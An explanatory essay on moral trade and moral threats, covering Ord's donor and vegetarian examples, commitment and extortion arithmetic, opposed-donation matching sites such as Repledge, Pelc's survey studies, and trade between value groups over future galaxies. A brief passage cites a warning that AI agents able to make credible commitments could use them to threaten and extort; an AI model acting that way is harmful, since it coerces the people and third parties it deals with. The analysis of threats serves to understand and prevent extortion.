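# Moral Trade and Moral Threats: How Agents with Different Values Can Bargain Without Coercion

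## What moral trade and moral threats are

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that each of them thinks makes the world better. A person who worries about farm animals and a person who worries about global poverty can each do something for the other's cause, and both may get more of what they care about than they would alone. A moral threat depends on the same kind of disagreement. Someone who doesn't mind hurting animals can threaten to hurt them unless someone who does mind pays. In both cases, one person may end up paying another not to do something, so telling trades from threats takes some care, and a rule against threats can easily rule out trades as well.

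### Moral trade and the default outcome

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering in modern meat production, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities and eats meat most of the time, mainly for convenience, since he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, and that either can end the deal at any time. Neither has persuaded the other, but Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in return for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost.

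Not every trade that does good is a moral trade. If two charities swap a car for a website redesign, both may think the result morally better, but the swap works because one needs a car and the other a website. It would work just as well if their directors agreed about everything. The definition does include trades in which only one side has a moral motive. For example, Victoria could pay a stranger to give up meat. The stranger gains only money, but the deal still depends on her caring about something the stranger doesn't, so Ord counts it as mixed moral trade. He calls a moral trade pure when both sides think the result morally better.

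Every trade starts from a default outcome, which is what happens if the parties make no agreement. Ord gives each option a pair of numbers, (c₁, c₂), for how choiceworthy it is on the first party's moral view and on the second's. A move from one option to another is a Pareto improvement if at least one number goes up and neither goes down. Because either party can refuse and get the default, (d₁, d₂), a freely made trade must satisfy c₁ ≥ d₁ and c₂ ≥ d₂, with at least one strictly greater.

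Sometimes no simple option beats the default for both people. Ord imagines two people who could achieve much more on a Sunday afternoon by working together on one project, but each would slightly rather work alone on their own project than help with the other's. They can flip a coin to decide whose project to work on, or the person whose project they pick can redirect some charitable giving to the other's cause. Either method can create an option that both prefer to working alone.

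A moral trade needs to be an improvement only in the view of the people making it. Ord grants that it can make things worse in the view of outsiders, or on the correct moral view if there is one, but he thinks it very unlikely that such losses would greatly outweigh the gains if people of all moral views took part.

### Alice, Bob and the animals

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-term future is likely to be, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use an example to show how a threat differs from a trade. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice credibly commits to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will then spend on things he considers worthless.

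A moral threat is a conditional commitment to do something the target finds morally bad, made to win a concession. Here Alice is the threatener, Bob is the target, and the concession is whatever Bob gives up so that she will leave the animals alone. If he refuses and she goes ahead, this is an executed threat.

Suppose each of them scores the world by their own values. The numbers below are invented, and only comparisons within a column mean anything.

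| Outcome | Value to Bob | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice absent | 100 | – |
| Alice present, no threat made (the default) | 100 | 50 |
| Alice threatens, Bob concedes | 70 | 80 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice carries out the threat | 40 | 45 |

Bob starts at 100 with or without Alice, because she wouldn't harm animals if she weren't threatening him. If he concedes, he drops to 70, because he loses resources he would have used for something he values. If he refuses, he drops to 40, because the animals suffer. Either way, he is worse off than if he had never met Alice, which is the feature MacAskill and Moorhouse pick out. If they had instead made a deal like Victoria and Paul's, both would have ended above the default, with Bob at, say, 110 and Alice at 60.

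Without the first two rows, though, the payment looks like a bargain, since Bob prefers 70 to 40 and Alice prefers 80 to 45. Tobias Baumann, who writes on how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that extortion, measured from the worst case, has the same payoffs as ordinary bargaining over the gains from trade. He therefore defines trade and extortion relative to the default. In a trade, the parties change their actions so that both do better than the default. In extortion, one party threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless it gets resources.

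*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, breaks extortion into several conditions, shown here with values from the table. The threatener must like surrender best (80), and the target must prefer the default to surrendering (100 against 70). Carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than doing nothing (45 against 50) and the target worse off than the default (40 against 100). Ordinary haggling doesn't meet the last condition. Hagglers do threaten each other, since every offer hints that the bidder will otherwise walk away, but walking away only returns the other side to the default.

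The first two rows agree for Bob only because Alice had no dealings with animals to begin with. Suppose she already ran a farm with cramped cages, for ordinary commercial reasons. Bob might well wish she had never gone into farming, but paying her to open the cages would still be a moral trade, since she put them there before anyone thought of charging him for their removal. In such a case, the default is a better test than Alice's absence.

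The default is also easier to manipulate. Ord points out that a man who doesn't care about animals could take up eating meat just so that someone will pay him to give it up. Ord answers that people would stop making such offers if they firmly believed that the offers made things worse. This gives some protection, but only if buyers can see the effects of their offers. Theorists of blackmail have also proposed several alternatives to defining the default as what someone would otherwise have done.

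### What the threat is aimed at

In Baumann's own example, Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob not to press it. This threat is aimed at Bob's own interests. If Alice instead threatened to harm animals, the harm would fall on others, and Bob would mind because of his moral views.

The philosopher Saba Bazargan (2014), in *Moral Coercion*, draws a similar line. In ordinary coercion the victim must choose between harms to her own interests, and in moral coercion between harms to innocent third parties. Bazargan's central case is a villain who will kill fifty hostages unless you kill one innocent person, so somebody innocent dies whether you comply or refuse. Alice's threat to the animals is what Bazargan calls a mixed case, because the harm would fall on third parties but meeting the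 demand would cost Bob money. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that negotiate for people, sorts its test scenarios by both the threatened harm and the demand. One label marks threats that would do moral rather than merely economic harm if carried out, and another marks demands that the target could meet only by behaving immorally, for instance by lying.

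The boundary between moral threats and ordinary threats is sometimes unclear. If a kidnapper threatens to kill a child, the child's parent has strong moral reasons to save the child, but probably isn't acting on moral reasons at all.

According to Bazargan, coercing people through what they care about is distinctive because the coercer arranges matters so that the victim would achieve her goals better if she didn't have them. A blackmailer, for example, would have no leverage over an adulterer who didn't care about secrecy. Bob's position is especially nasty because his concern for animals puts them in danger. If he stopped caring about them, Alice would gain nothing by threatening them and they would be safe. He also can't refuse and take the loss himself, as a man being robbed might, because the animals would suffer it.

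This has been tried publicly at least once, possibly as a joke. In 2005 the website SaveToby.com showed endearing pictures of a pet rabbit and announced that its owner would butcher and eat it on 30 June unless readers sent $50,000. Legal scholar Stephen Sachs's law-review comment *Saving Toby* (2006) discusses the legal questions this raised. It is unclear how much the site took in, since Snopes reported that the running total on its main page was an imitation counter that the operators raised from time to time. The threat put no reader at risk, so it had force only for people who cared what happened to the rabbit.

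The definition doesn't depend on Alice's motives. She may want the money for herself or for a cause she sincerely thinks is more important than animals. *Extortion and trade negotiations* notes that one can extort fair treatment out of somebody, and that many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement would count as extortion on some views of what the default is. Calling something a moral threat describes its structure and leaves open whether the threatener's goal was good.

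### Why a threat needs a commitment

Once Bob has refused, hurting the animals would only take Alice from 50 to 45, as her column shows. If Bob knows this, he can refuse, expect her to back down, and stay at 100. The threat works only if she can convince him that she would go through with it.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a person who makes such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, either beforehand or afterwards. He does have an incentive to bind himself to doing so, because if the threat works, he won't have to carry it out. A commitment is a step that binds an agent to a later action, including one it would not then want to take. The threatener might stake his reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the decision to a representative whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none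 of the further losses. Schelling illustrates the tactic with a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, so that another driver who sees this has to yield.

The table shows roughly how committed Alice must be for her threat to work. If Bob thinks that she will follow through with probability p, refusing is worth 100 − 60p to him and conceding is worth 70, so he does better to concede once p exceeds one half. If Alice has bound herself to follow through and Bob concedes with probability q, threatening is worth 80q + 45(1 − q) to her, which beats the default of 50 once q exceeds one in seven. A threat that would hurt the threatener only a little to carry out can therefore be worth making even to people who usually refuse. SaveToby's owner, by contrast, let the June deadline pass and set another for November 2006, which suggests that he hadn't firmly bound himself to carry out his threat.

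Commitment also explains how threats can be carried out even when neither side wants them to be. Schelling observes that once a threat has failed, it no longer serves its purpose, and the commitment is the only remaining reason to carry it out. Both parties would then like to undo the commitment, but may be unable to.

Making it harder to commit, in order to stop threats, would also hinder trades in which one side has to act first and rely on the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents that can make credible commitments may also be able to make credible threats, and so to extort. Schelling notes that a promise is a commitment to the other party, who can release the promiser from it, whereas a threat is useless if its target can cancel it. On that basis, a court could in principle enforce promises but not threats. This would do little to stop a threatener who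 relies on reputation instead of the courts.

### Two harms

Threats do damage both when they are carried out and when the target concedes. If Bob concedes, no animal suffers, but resources pass from someone who would have used them well, by his own standards, to someone who won't. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people with the correct moral view may be less inclined to threaten others, in which case they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat is ever carried out. Conceding can also lead to losses beyond the sum demanded because, as Baumann notes, it encourages others to make similar threats.

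When Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer, though nobody wanted that for its own sake, and even Alice is worse off than if she had made no threat. According to a note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold something good that she could easily produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about these versions, because a threatener can generally get more leverage for the same sacrifice by threatening a specific harm. The harm that executed threats could do depends on the resources behind them, which could be vast in the long-term future.

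A target can't easily avoid both losing money and having the threat carried out. If Bob always pays, the animals are safe, but he loses money to anyone who threatens to hurt them. If he is known to always refuse, few people will threaten him, but someone who has already committed to the threat, or who doesn't believe he will refuse, will hurt the animals.

The eight cases that follow test whether we can use the default outcome to tell a trade from a threat in practice, and whether measures that prevent threats still allow trade. Two donors who cancel their opposed gifts, and groups with different values who divide up the future, could gain a great deal from trade, and these cases consider how much of that gain threats could destroy. Carbon credits that paid factories to destroy a gas show how people can make the default worse when they earn money by doing so. Blackmail is difficult for any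 definition of the default, since the blackmailer often threatens to do something legal. When migrants are sent to a border or hostages are held for ransom, the threats are real, and governments have had to choose between paying and refusing. The remaining two cases are attempts to design bargaining rules that don't reward threats and surrogate goals that give a threatener something harmless to target.

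## Two opposed donors who cancel their gifts

Victoria and Paul could trade because neither much minded what the other wanted, but people who want opposite things can also trade. In Ord's other main example, Rebecca, who defends the right to bear arms, is about to give $1,000 to a charity opposing a gun-control bill, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will work against each other, and that both donors think well of Oxfam. Each would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than $1,000 go to each side, so they agree to give their money to Oxfam instead.

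Rebecca and Christopher had each planned their gift before they knew about the other's, and neither planned it to get something in return for cancelling it. This is why their deal counts as a trade. A website that wants to arrange such deals between strangers has to establish that the same is true of its users.

The sums don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could cancel $1,000 on each side and leave him giving $9,000 to gun control. The deal can also work if the donors disagree somewhat about which charity is more effective. Suppose each donor thinks their own side gets twice as much out of a dollar as the other side does. Each then expects the opposing $1,000 to undo only half of their own gift, so they value the original plan the same as an unopposed $500 gift to their own side. The alternative is $2,000 for Oxfam, which each should accept if a dollar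 to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own lobbyists. Ord imagines a market in which donors name their own rates, for example by offering to cancel each dollar against 80 cents pledged to the other side.

The donors need a third cause that they both like. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc argues in a January 2025 draft paper, *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, that polarisation makes such causes harder to find because it turns questions that once had little to do with party politics, such as vaccination, into partisan ones.

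### Ord's graphs

Ord draws cases like these as graphs. Each dot is an option. Its height is the first person's score for that option, and its distance to the right is the second person's score. If the two people agree about most things, the dots cluster around a line that rises to the right, and if they are opposed, the line falls. One dot is the default, and a trade can only move the two people to a dot that is no lower and no further to the left. A neutral onlooker would hope that they choose a Pareto optimal dot, from which no Pareto improvement is possible. Several dots may qualify, and the choice among them depends on how the two people bargain.

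For Rebecca and Christopher, the Oxfam deal is above and to the right of the default, so they can take it. The two people with a free Sunday afternoon had a harder problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working alone scores (5, 5), working together on the first person's project scores (10, 4), and working together on the second person's project scores (4, 10). Each joint project leaves one person below 5, but a coin toss between the two projects is worth (7, 7), so both people prefer it to working alone. They also prefer any other lottery that gives the first project a chance between one in six and five in six. If both people are neutral about risk, these lotteries lie on a straight line between the two projects on the graph.

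Side payments can do even better. Suppose the two people choose the first person's project, and in return the first person redirects some charitable giving to a charity the second prefers. If this makes the outcome 2 worse for the first person and 5 better for the second, the result is (8, 9), which both prefer to the coin toss. The side payment lets them also benefit from their disagreement about which charity is better. Side payments beat lotteries in Ord's own example too, and he expects this to be the usual result.

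All of this depends on what the default is. If Rebecca can convince Christopher that the default is worse for him than it really is, he may accept a deal that leaves him worse off than he would have been without her.

### Two kinds of trust

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other party will do what it promised. This can be hard to have, since Victoria, for example, can't watch Paul eat every meal. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party wouldn't have done its part without the deal. Victoria might lack this too, because Paul might have been about to give up meat for his health.

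Pelc's model of two donors helps to show what each kind is worth. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100, which they can give to their own party or to the conservation of public parks, which both of them like. Let D and R be the amounts that go to the Democratic and Republican parties. The Democrat's payoff is

γ(D − R) + α(200 − D − R)

where γ measures how strongly she feels about party politics and α is the value to her of a dollar spent on parks. The Republican's payoff has the same form, with D and R swapped and his own γ. If γ is 1 and α is 0.3 for both of them, the payoffs are as follows, with the Democrat's first.

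| | Republican gives to parks | Republican gives to party |
|---|---|---|
| **Democrat gives to parks** | 60, 60 | −70, 130 |
| **Democrat gives to party** | 130, −70 | 0, 0 |

Both donors do better if they divert their gifts to the parks than if they both give to their parties. But whatever the Republican does, the Democrat gains another 70 by secretly giving to her party after all, because a dollar is worth 1 to her there and only 0.3 in the parks. The Republican has the same incentive to cheat, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. If refusing the deal means that both give to their parties, the Democrat should accept only if she thinks the Republican is more than 7/13 (about 54 per cent) likely to keep his word. A keener Democrat, with a γ of 2, would lose 170 if he cheated, and would need to be about 74 per cent sure that he would keep his word.

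Ord suggests several remedies for a lack of factual trust. Friends may believe each other. People with a continuing deal can ask to see donation receipts every year and stop if the other has stopped. They can also put money in escrow and forfeit it if they break the agreement. In Pelc's example, a deposit worth more than 70 to each donor would remove the temptation to cheat if cheating were always discovered. A larger deposit would work even if cheating often went undiscovered.

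A deposit cannot create counterfactual trust. Suppose the Republican had always intended to give his $100 to the parks. Without a deal, the Democrat would have given to her party unopposed and scored 130. With the deal she scores 60, which she mistakenly thinks is a gain from 0. She actually loses 70, the same amount she would lose if he broke his promise, because in both cases only she has given anything up. But he has kept his promise, so a court would have nothing to enforce.

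Even people themselves can find it hard to know what they would have done without a deal. Paul may be sure that he wasn't going to become a vegetarian this year, but he can't be as sure about the next ten. Ord therefore thinks counterfactual trust is easiest to establish in short deals, and between friends or people of known character. Shoppers seldom need to worry about it, because shops don't usually give their goods away.

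### Swapping votes

The best-known moral trades are exchanges of votes. An independent senator who holds the balance of power may support several government bills in return for one policy she cares about a great deal. In 2000, websites offered ordinary American voters a similar trade. A voter in a safe state might prefer Al Gore to Ralph Nader and Nader to George W. Bush, while a voter in a swing state prefers Nader to Gore and Gore to Bush. If both vote for their favourites, Gore gets a vote in a state where it will almost certainly make no difference. If they swap, he gets one where it might decide the election. Nader gets one vote either way, and it counts equally towards the 5 per cent of the national vote his party needs for federal funding.

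Strangers voting by secret ballot can't check how the other voted, although they need to trust each other only until election day. Counterfactual trust was also a problem, because a voter in a safe state who had already decided on Nader could pose as a Gore supporter and win Gore a vote in a swing state in return for a Nader vote that would have been cast anyway.

California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, had a different objection. He threatened to prosecute the operators of one site for what he called "vote-buying", and the sites quickly shut down. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Threat to Vote Trading Websites* reports that no money or other financial benefit had changed hands, though it isn't a neutral source because the ACLU's lawyers represented the operators. In *Porter v. Bowen*, in August 2007, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the First Amendment protected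 both the swaps, which were honest and unpaid, and the websites' mechanisms for arranging them. JURIST's *US appeals court rules California wrong to shut down 2000 vote-swapping websites* (2007) reports that the court rejected California's argument that the state had to prevent fraud and corruption.

Three judges wanted the court to rehear the case, but it refused in March 2008, according to Ballot Access News. One of them, Andrew Kleinfeld, thought the case was about buying votes. "Instead of cash, or beer or cigars, the buyers offered promises," he wrote, as Courthouse News reported. He was right that a promise can be worth as much to a voter as beer, but someone who sells a vote for beer has stopped trying to influence the election. Both swappers were still trying to get a better result from it, which made their swap a pure moral trade in Ord's terms.

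### What happened to Repledge

A website called Repledge tried to do for presidential campaigns what the onlooker did for Rebecca and Christopher. Eric Zolt, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it with two colleagues. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign-finance law, described the scheme in *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015). Members pledge money to a candidate and name a charity. If supporters of one candidate pledge $1,000 and supporters of the opponent pledge $700, then $1,400 goes to charity, the first candidate gets the remaining $300, and the second gets nothing. The site spreads the unmatched money evenly among the members on the larger side. If ten people pledge $100 each to one candidate and twenty people pledge $20 each to the other, each of the ten sends $60 to the candidate and $40 to charity.

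Repledge had a good answer to the problem of factual trust. Once a payment company had put a hold on each member's card, nobody could withdraw a pledge, and the company would move all the money itself.

Ord reports that the FEC's commissioners tied 3–3 on the site, and Pelc reports that they approved it. Both are right, but Ord describes the 2012 decision and Pelc the 2015 one. The commission needs four votes to issue an opinion. According to the FEC's *Certification* (2012), two drafts failed 3–3 on 10 May 2012, each supported by the three commissioners who hadn't voted for the other. A draft opinion by the FEC (2012) would have banned the scheme on the grounds that corporations may not facilitate contributions to candidates. Zolt asked again in 2015. Two more drafts failed on 29 October, one 1–5 and the other 3–3, according to the FEC's *Certification* (2015). The commission approved the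 plan on 9 November, the month after Ord's article came out.

The commissioners reasoned that a pledge is a conditional promise, and so not yet a contribution. They saw Repledge as working for the donors, who would pay it a fee, rather than for the campaigns. They also found no attempt to influence the election, as long as the site treated both candidates alike and fixed its matching rule in advance.

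Repledge never cancelled a real donation, and there are two accounts of why. Pelc writes that it lacked funds, and gives the founder's estimate that running it in 2012 would have cost $2 million, mostly for a system to take card payments. In 2020 Eric Neyman, then a graduate student planning a successor, spoke to Zolt and a co-founder. They told him that the main obstacle had been legal, because the parties would very likely sue a site that was taking their money, and the FEC's ruling could be interpreted in more than one way. Zolt roughly estimated that building something similar would cost $250,000. The two accounts are compatible if much of the missing money was for lawyers, but that doesn't explain why one estimate is eight times the other.

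There have been later attempts. Neyman's project, Pact, ended mostly because it was nobody's first priority, as he explained in a comment on *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a post about a similar site. A nonprofit called DuelGood matches donors to opposed causes instead of opposed candidates. Ord had suggested this as a way to avoid election law.

These sites all assume that equal gifts cancel out. In Pelc's formula they do, because only the difference between D and R affects the contest. In a real campaign, the ratio might matter as well. If one candidate has $10 million and the other $8 million, both can advertise widely. If donors on each side cancel $8 million, the first candidate has $2 million and the second has no advertising at all. One critic of Double Impact describes an extreme case in which nearly everybody cancels their gifts, and a single donor who gives $1 million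 directly pays for the only advertisements in the race. The problem is negligible while a site handles a tiny share of campaign money, as all of these would have at first, but it would limit how far they could grow.

The choice of charity can also spoil the deal. Rebecca and Christopher both liked Oxfam, but Repledge let each member choose a charity independently. A Republican might cancel a gift and find that the Democrat's matching $100 had gone to Planned Parenthood, a charity he opposes. One of Neyman's commenters suggested asking users which charities they object to and excluding those.

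### How many people would agree

Pelc asked Americans in 2024 whether they would accept deals like these. In his first study, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting Taylor, who intended to give $100 to the opposite cause. A mutual friend suggests that they both give the money instead to a charity that the respondent had picked from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. Pelc randomly assigned each person a deal about donations to parties or one about donations to pro-choice and pro-life organisations. Of those who considered the party deal, 86.2 per cent accepted it, compared with 73 per cent for the deal on reproductive rights.

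This surprised Pelc, so he designed a second study to make the deal less attractive. He ran it from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign, with 2,139 Democrats and Republicans. The money would go to public parks, and the other donor was either a moderate or a strongly committed supporter of the opposing party. About 83 per cent still agreed. Strong partisans were less willing than moderate ones (78 per cent against 88), but the other donor's level of commitment made almost no difference.

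That last result surprised Pelc, who had expected people to see more value in stopping a committed opponent. He suggests that this attraction and a dislike of dealing with committed opponents may have cancelled out. A simpler explanation is that, in his own formula, the Democrat's payoff doesn't depend on the Republican's γ. Keeping $100 from the Republican Party is worth the same to her however much he minds giving it up. Her own γ doesn't affect her gain from an honest deal either, which is 200α however strongly she feels. Strong feelings make the deal worse for her only if he might cheat. In the first study, the main reservation people chose most often was that Taylor might not keep the bargain. Of 1,122 people, 305 chose it for the party deal and 256 for the deal on reproductive rights. Only 44 felt that the party deal would betray their beliefs, but 140 felt this about the deal on reproductive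 rights.

Half the people in the first study had read a short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes on each other's bills. The rest had read about the stages a bill goes through. Pelc expected the first text to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to agree. The effect was concentrated among those whose answers to other questions leaned towards deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. It was absent among those who leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Pelc suspects that the comparison with vote trading brought out a distaste for bargaining over principles. If so, sites like Repledge might do better not to advertise themselves as markets.

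In Pelc's first study, consequentialists were slightly more willing to make these deals, though the difference was only weakly significant, and political ideology made no difference. In the second, consequentialists were no more willing than others. These results don't support the claims in his introduction that consequentialists are significantly more open to the deals and conservatives significantly less. Religion is a better predictor. Atheists were clearly more willing than other people in the second study, though the difference fell just short of significance in the first. Believers were less willing the more their religion mattered to them.

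Ord argued that moral trade should appeal to deontologists too, as long as it doesn't require them to do anything they think is forbidden. Pelc's figures support this, since most people in the first study leaned towards deontology and large majorities still agreed. Deontologists may also make better partners. Ord notes that someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise will keep one even when nobody is checking, whereas under most forms of consequentialism a person should break it if that would do more good and have no further bad effects.

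These people were spending imaginary money. Neyman's *Status update* reported in 2021 that Pact's team had emailed about 2,000 real campaign donors and received five replies, all from Democrats, three of whom were interested in using the platform. This is weak evidence of how donors would respond to a proper offer, because the emails came from strangers and only about 12 per cent were opened. But Neyman estimated that for such emails to be worthwhile, one recipient in 400 would have to be interested and also ask to hear more, and only one person did both.

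### From a false pledge to a threat

Pelc also spared his respondents the hardest question, whether the other donor really intended to give to the other side, by telling them so as a fact. A website has only the donor's word for it. Commenters on *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations*, DuelGood's request for advice, pointed out that somebody who was already going to give to the charity that receives the redirected money can pose as a donor to gun rights, and so cancel a real gift to gun control. One commenter called this a swindle and added that swindlers have more reason to join than honest donors, since they give nothing up. Honest donors who realise this will leave, and then the site will have nothing to offer.

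The same commenter proposed that users hand over their money at the start, with instructions to send it to the political cause if no match is found. Repledge's rules had much the same effect. Someone who only pretends to support gun rights then risks funding them. But a donor who had planned to give $500 to the cause and $500 to the charity can still cheat by putting $500 into the site, seeing where it goes, and sending the other $500 to whichever one didn't receive it.

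Neyman considered sending only half of the matched money to charity and the rest to the campaigns. A false donor's $100, matched with an honest $100, would then produce $100 for charity, no more than the false donor could have given directly. That removes the incentive to lie for people who care only about charity, but it halves the good that honest donors can do, and it doesn't deter people who also care a little about the election. One of Neyman's commenters suggested asking for evidence of party membership or past political donations. Such evidence is hard to fake after the fact, but asking for it would shut out first-time donors.

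The swindler only lies about what he would have done. He becomes a threatener if he is prepared to actually do it when the other donor refuses to pay him. Suppose Ray doesn't care about politics and has never thought of donating to a party. He learns that a Democrat is about to give her party $100, and announces that he will give $100 to the Republicans unless she pays him $40 of it. On Pelc's scale, with γ at 1, she would have scored 100 if Ray had kept quiet. If she pays, she scores 60, and if she refuses and he goes ahead, she scores 0.

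A lukewarm Republican who really had been about to give $100 could make her the same offer at the same price. She would then gain by accepting, because her default would have been 0. In both cases her party would end up with $60 and the Republicans with nothing, and she might be unable to tell the two men apart. They differ only in what each would have done if he had never thought of her money.

To carry out his threat, however, Ray must spend $100 on something he doesn't want. The Democrat does better to pay him only if she thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that he will do it. If he binds himself, he gains $40 each time a target pays and loses $100 each time one refuses, so he comes out ahead only if more than five targets in seven pay. Alice needed only one in seven, because she would lose less by carrying out her threat to hurt animals. Ray's odds would improve if he threatened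 several donors with the same gift, or if he cared a little about the Republicans himself. A real Republican donor might announce a gift of $300 when he had planned to give $100, and paying him off would then be partly a trade and partly a concession to a threat.

Repledge's ban on withdrawing pledges would discourage bluffers but also give a threatener like Ray a ready-made way to commit himself to his threat. The site would stop Ray anyway, because it pays matched money to charities and he couldn't collect his $40. People who want the money to go to a charity, or want to drain the other side's funds, could still exploit the site.

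In *Counterfactual Trust*, the blogger jefftk (2014) suggests that this difficulty explains why we object to some deals that benefit both sides. For example, a neighbour might offer, for a fee, not to add a storey that would block your view of the sea. If he wants the storey, but less than you want the view, you both gain from the payment. But you can't easily tell whether he wants the storey or planned it only to get paid, and if such payments became normal, more neighbours would draw up plans. Jefftk expects the same problem in a busy market for promises to give up meat, where buyers couldn't easily tell which sellers had ever wanted the meat.

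## A future divided among groups with different values

Rebecca and Christopher traded over $1,000 each. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider moral trades over the use of whole galaxies. They ask how likely the future is to be "mostly great", meaning it achieves more than half of its potential value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, based on an earlier essay in the same series, that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible. A future without poverty or disease could still fall far short if people filled it with the wrong kinds of lives. People might reach that narrow range by coming to agree about what is good or, if they still disagree, by trading. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will agree. They have more hope for trade, but think that threats could ruin it.

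### Why moral views may not converge

Most people today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is weak evidence that people will agree in the far future, because these things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support building hospitals. Once technology lets each of them create exactly the lives they think best, their plans may have little in common. The first might make beings who live in permanent bliss and hardly want anything, and the second might see no point in them.

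Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, after its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. In a note to the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would make that distance ten times as large. Anyone who thinks that good arguments pull people towards moral truth would reject the model's assumption that reflection has no particular direction.

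The essay therefore considers what would happen with and without moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are such truths, they may strike most people as alien. People might learn them and not care, or avoid learning them for fear of having to act on them. If there are none, nothing beyond people's own starting points would lead them to agree. Even two people who wanted as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best, and on what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

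Great wealth might make people more generous, since anyone can use only so much food and housing. But some people might want endless copies of themselves, or galaxies to collect. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of the income their wealth could earn. This is weaker evidence of selfishness than it looks, because billionaires reinvest most of that income. A note to the essay estimates that gifts make up perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend.

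*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarises the essay and includes replies to readers' comments. One reader, OscarD, suggests that a few people who seek moral truth could slowly persuade everyone else. Moorhouse replies that this would work only if better moral views were also more persuasive, and that bad ideas might spread more easily even among people who reason well.

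### What trade could achieve

Trade requires much less agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million (about 8,000 people at today's population), comes to hold the correct moral view and wants to act on it. This minority could still get much of what they want if other people don't value the same resources. A rich collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most of their owners would rather have the money.

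In the essay's main example, most people have ordinary moral views and would be satisfied with a flourishing civilisation in the Milky Way. A smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much well-being in the universe as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. The Milky Way has between 100 and 400 billion stars, and Forethought estimates that our civilisation could affect 10²² stars in total. The utilitarians would therefore give up at most about four stars in every hundred billion, and both groups would get nearly everything they want.

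Groups could trade over other differences too. Some may want resources soon while others are willing to wait, and some may accept the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Groups can also produce what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good, which serves two views. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

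MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to remove many of the usual obstacles. AI delegates could search for bargains with very little effort, and unbreakable contracts would provide what Ord calls factual trust. The delegates and contracts would do less for counterfactual trust. The essay mostly imagines groups bargaining over claims to resources in other galaxies that nobody has reached yet. If a group offers not to fill its galaxies with something its neighbours hate, they will have no past behaviour from which to judge whether it ever meant to.

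In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a race to build the first AI that could take control of the future. The race is between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth nothing, so with even chances each side can expect 50. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that this would be worth about 60 to each side.

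The default in this example is a fight, and Tomasik thinks the terms of a compromise would depend on each side's chance of winning. He dislikes this but sees no way around it. Tying the terms to the chance of winning also gives each side a reason to prepare for a fight it doesn't want. Those preparations make the default worse for the other side.

Tomasik also considers people who would give up some of their stars if others stopped running computer programs that suffer and used programs that don't suffer but need slightly more resources. As when Bob paid the farmer to open the cages, this is a trade if the others wanted the original programs for their own reasons. If they designed the programs to suffer so that someone would give them something to stop, it is extortion.

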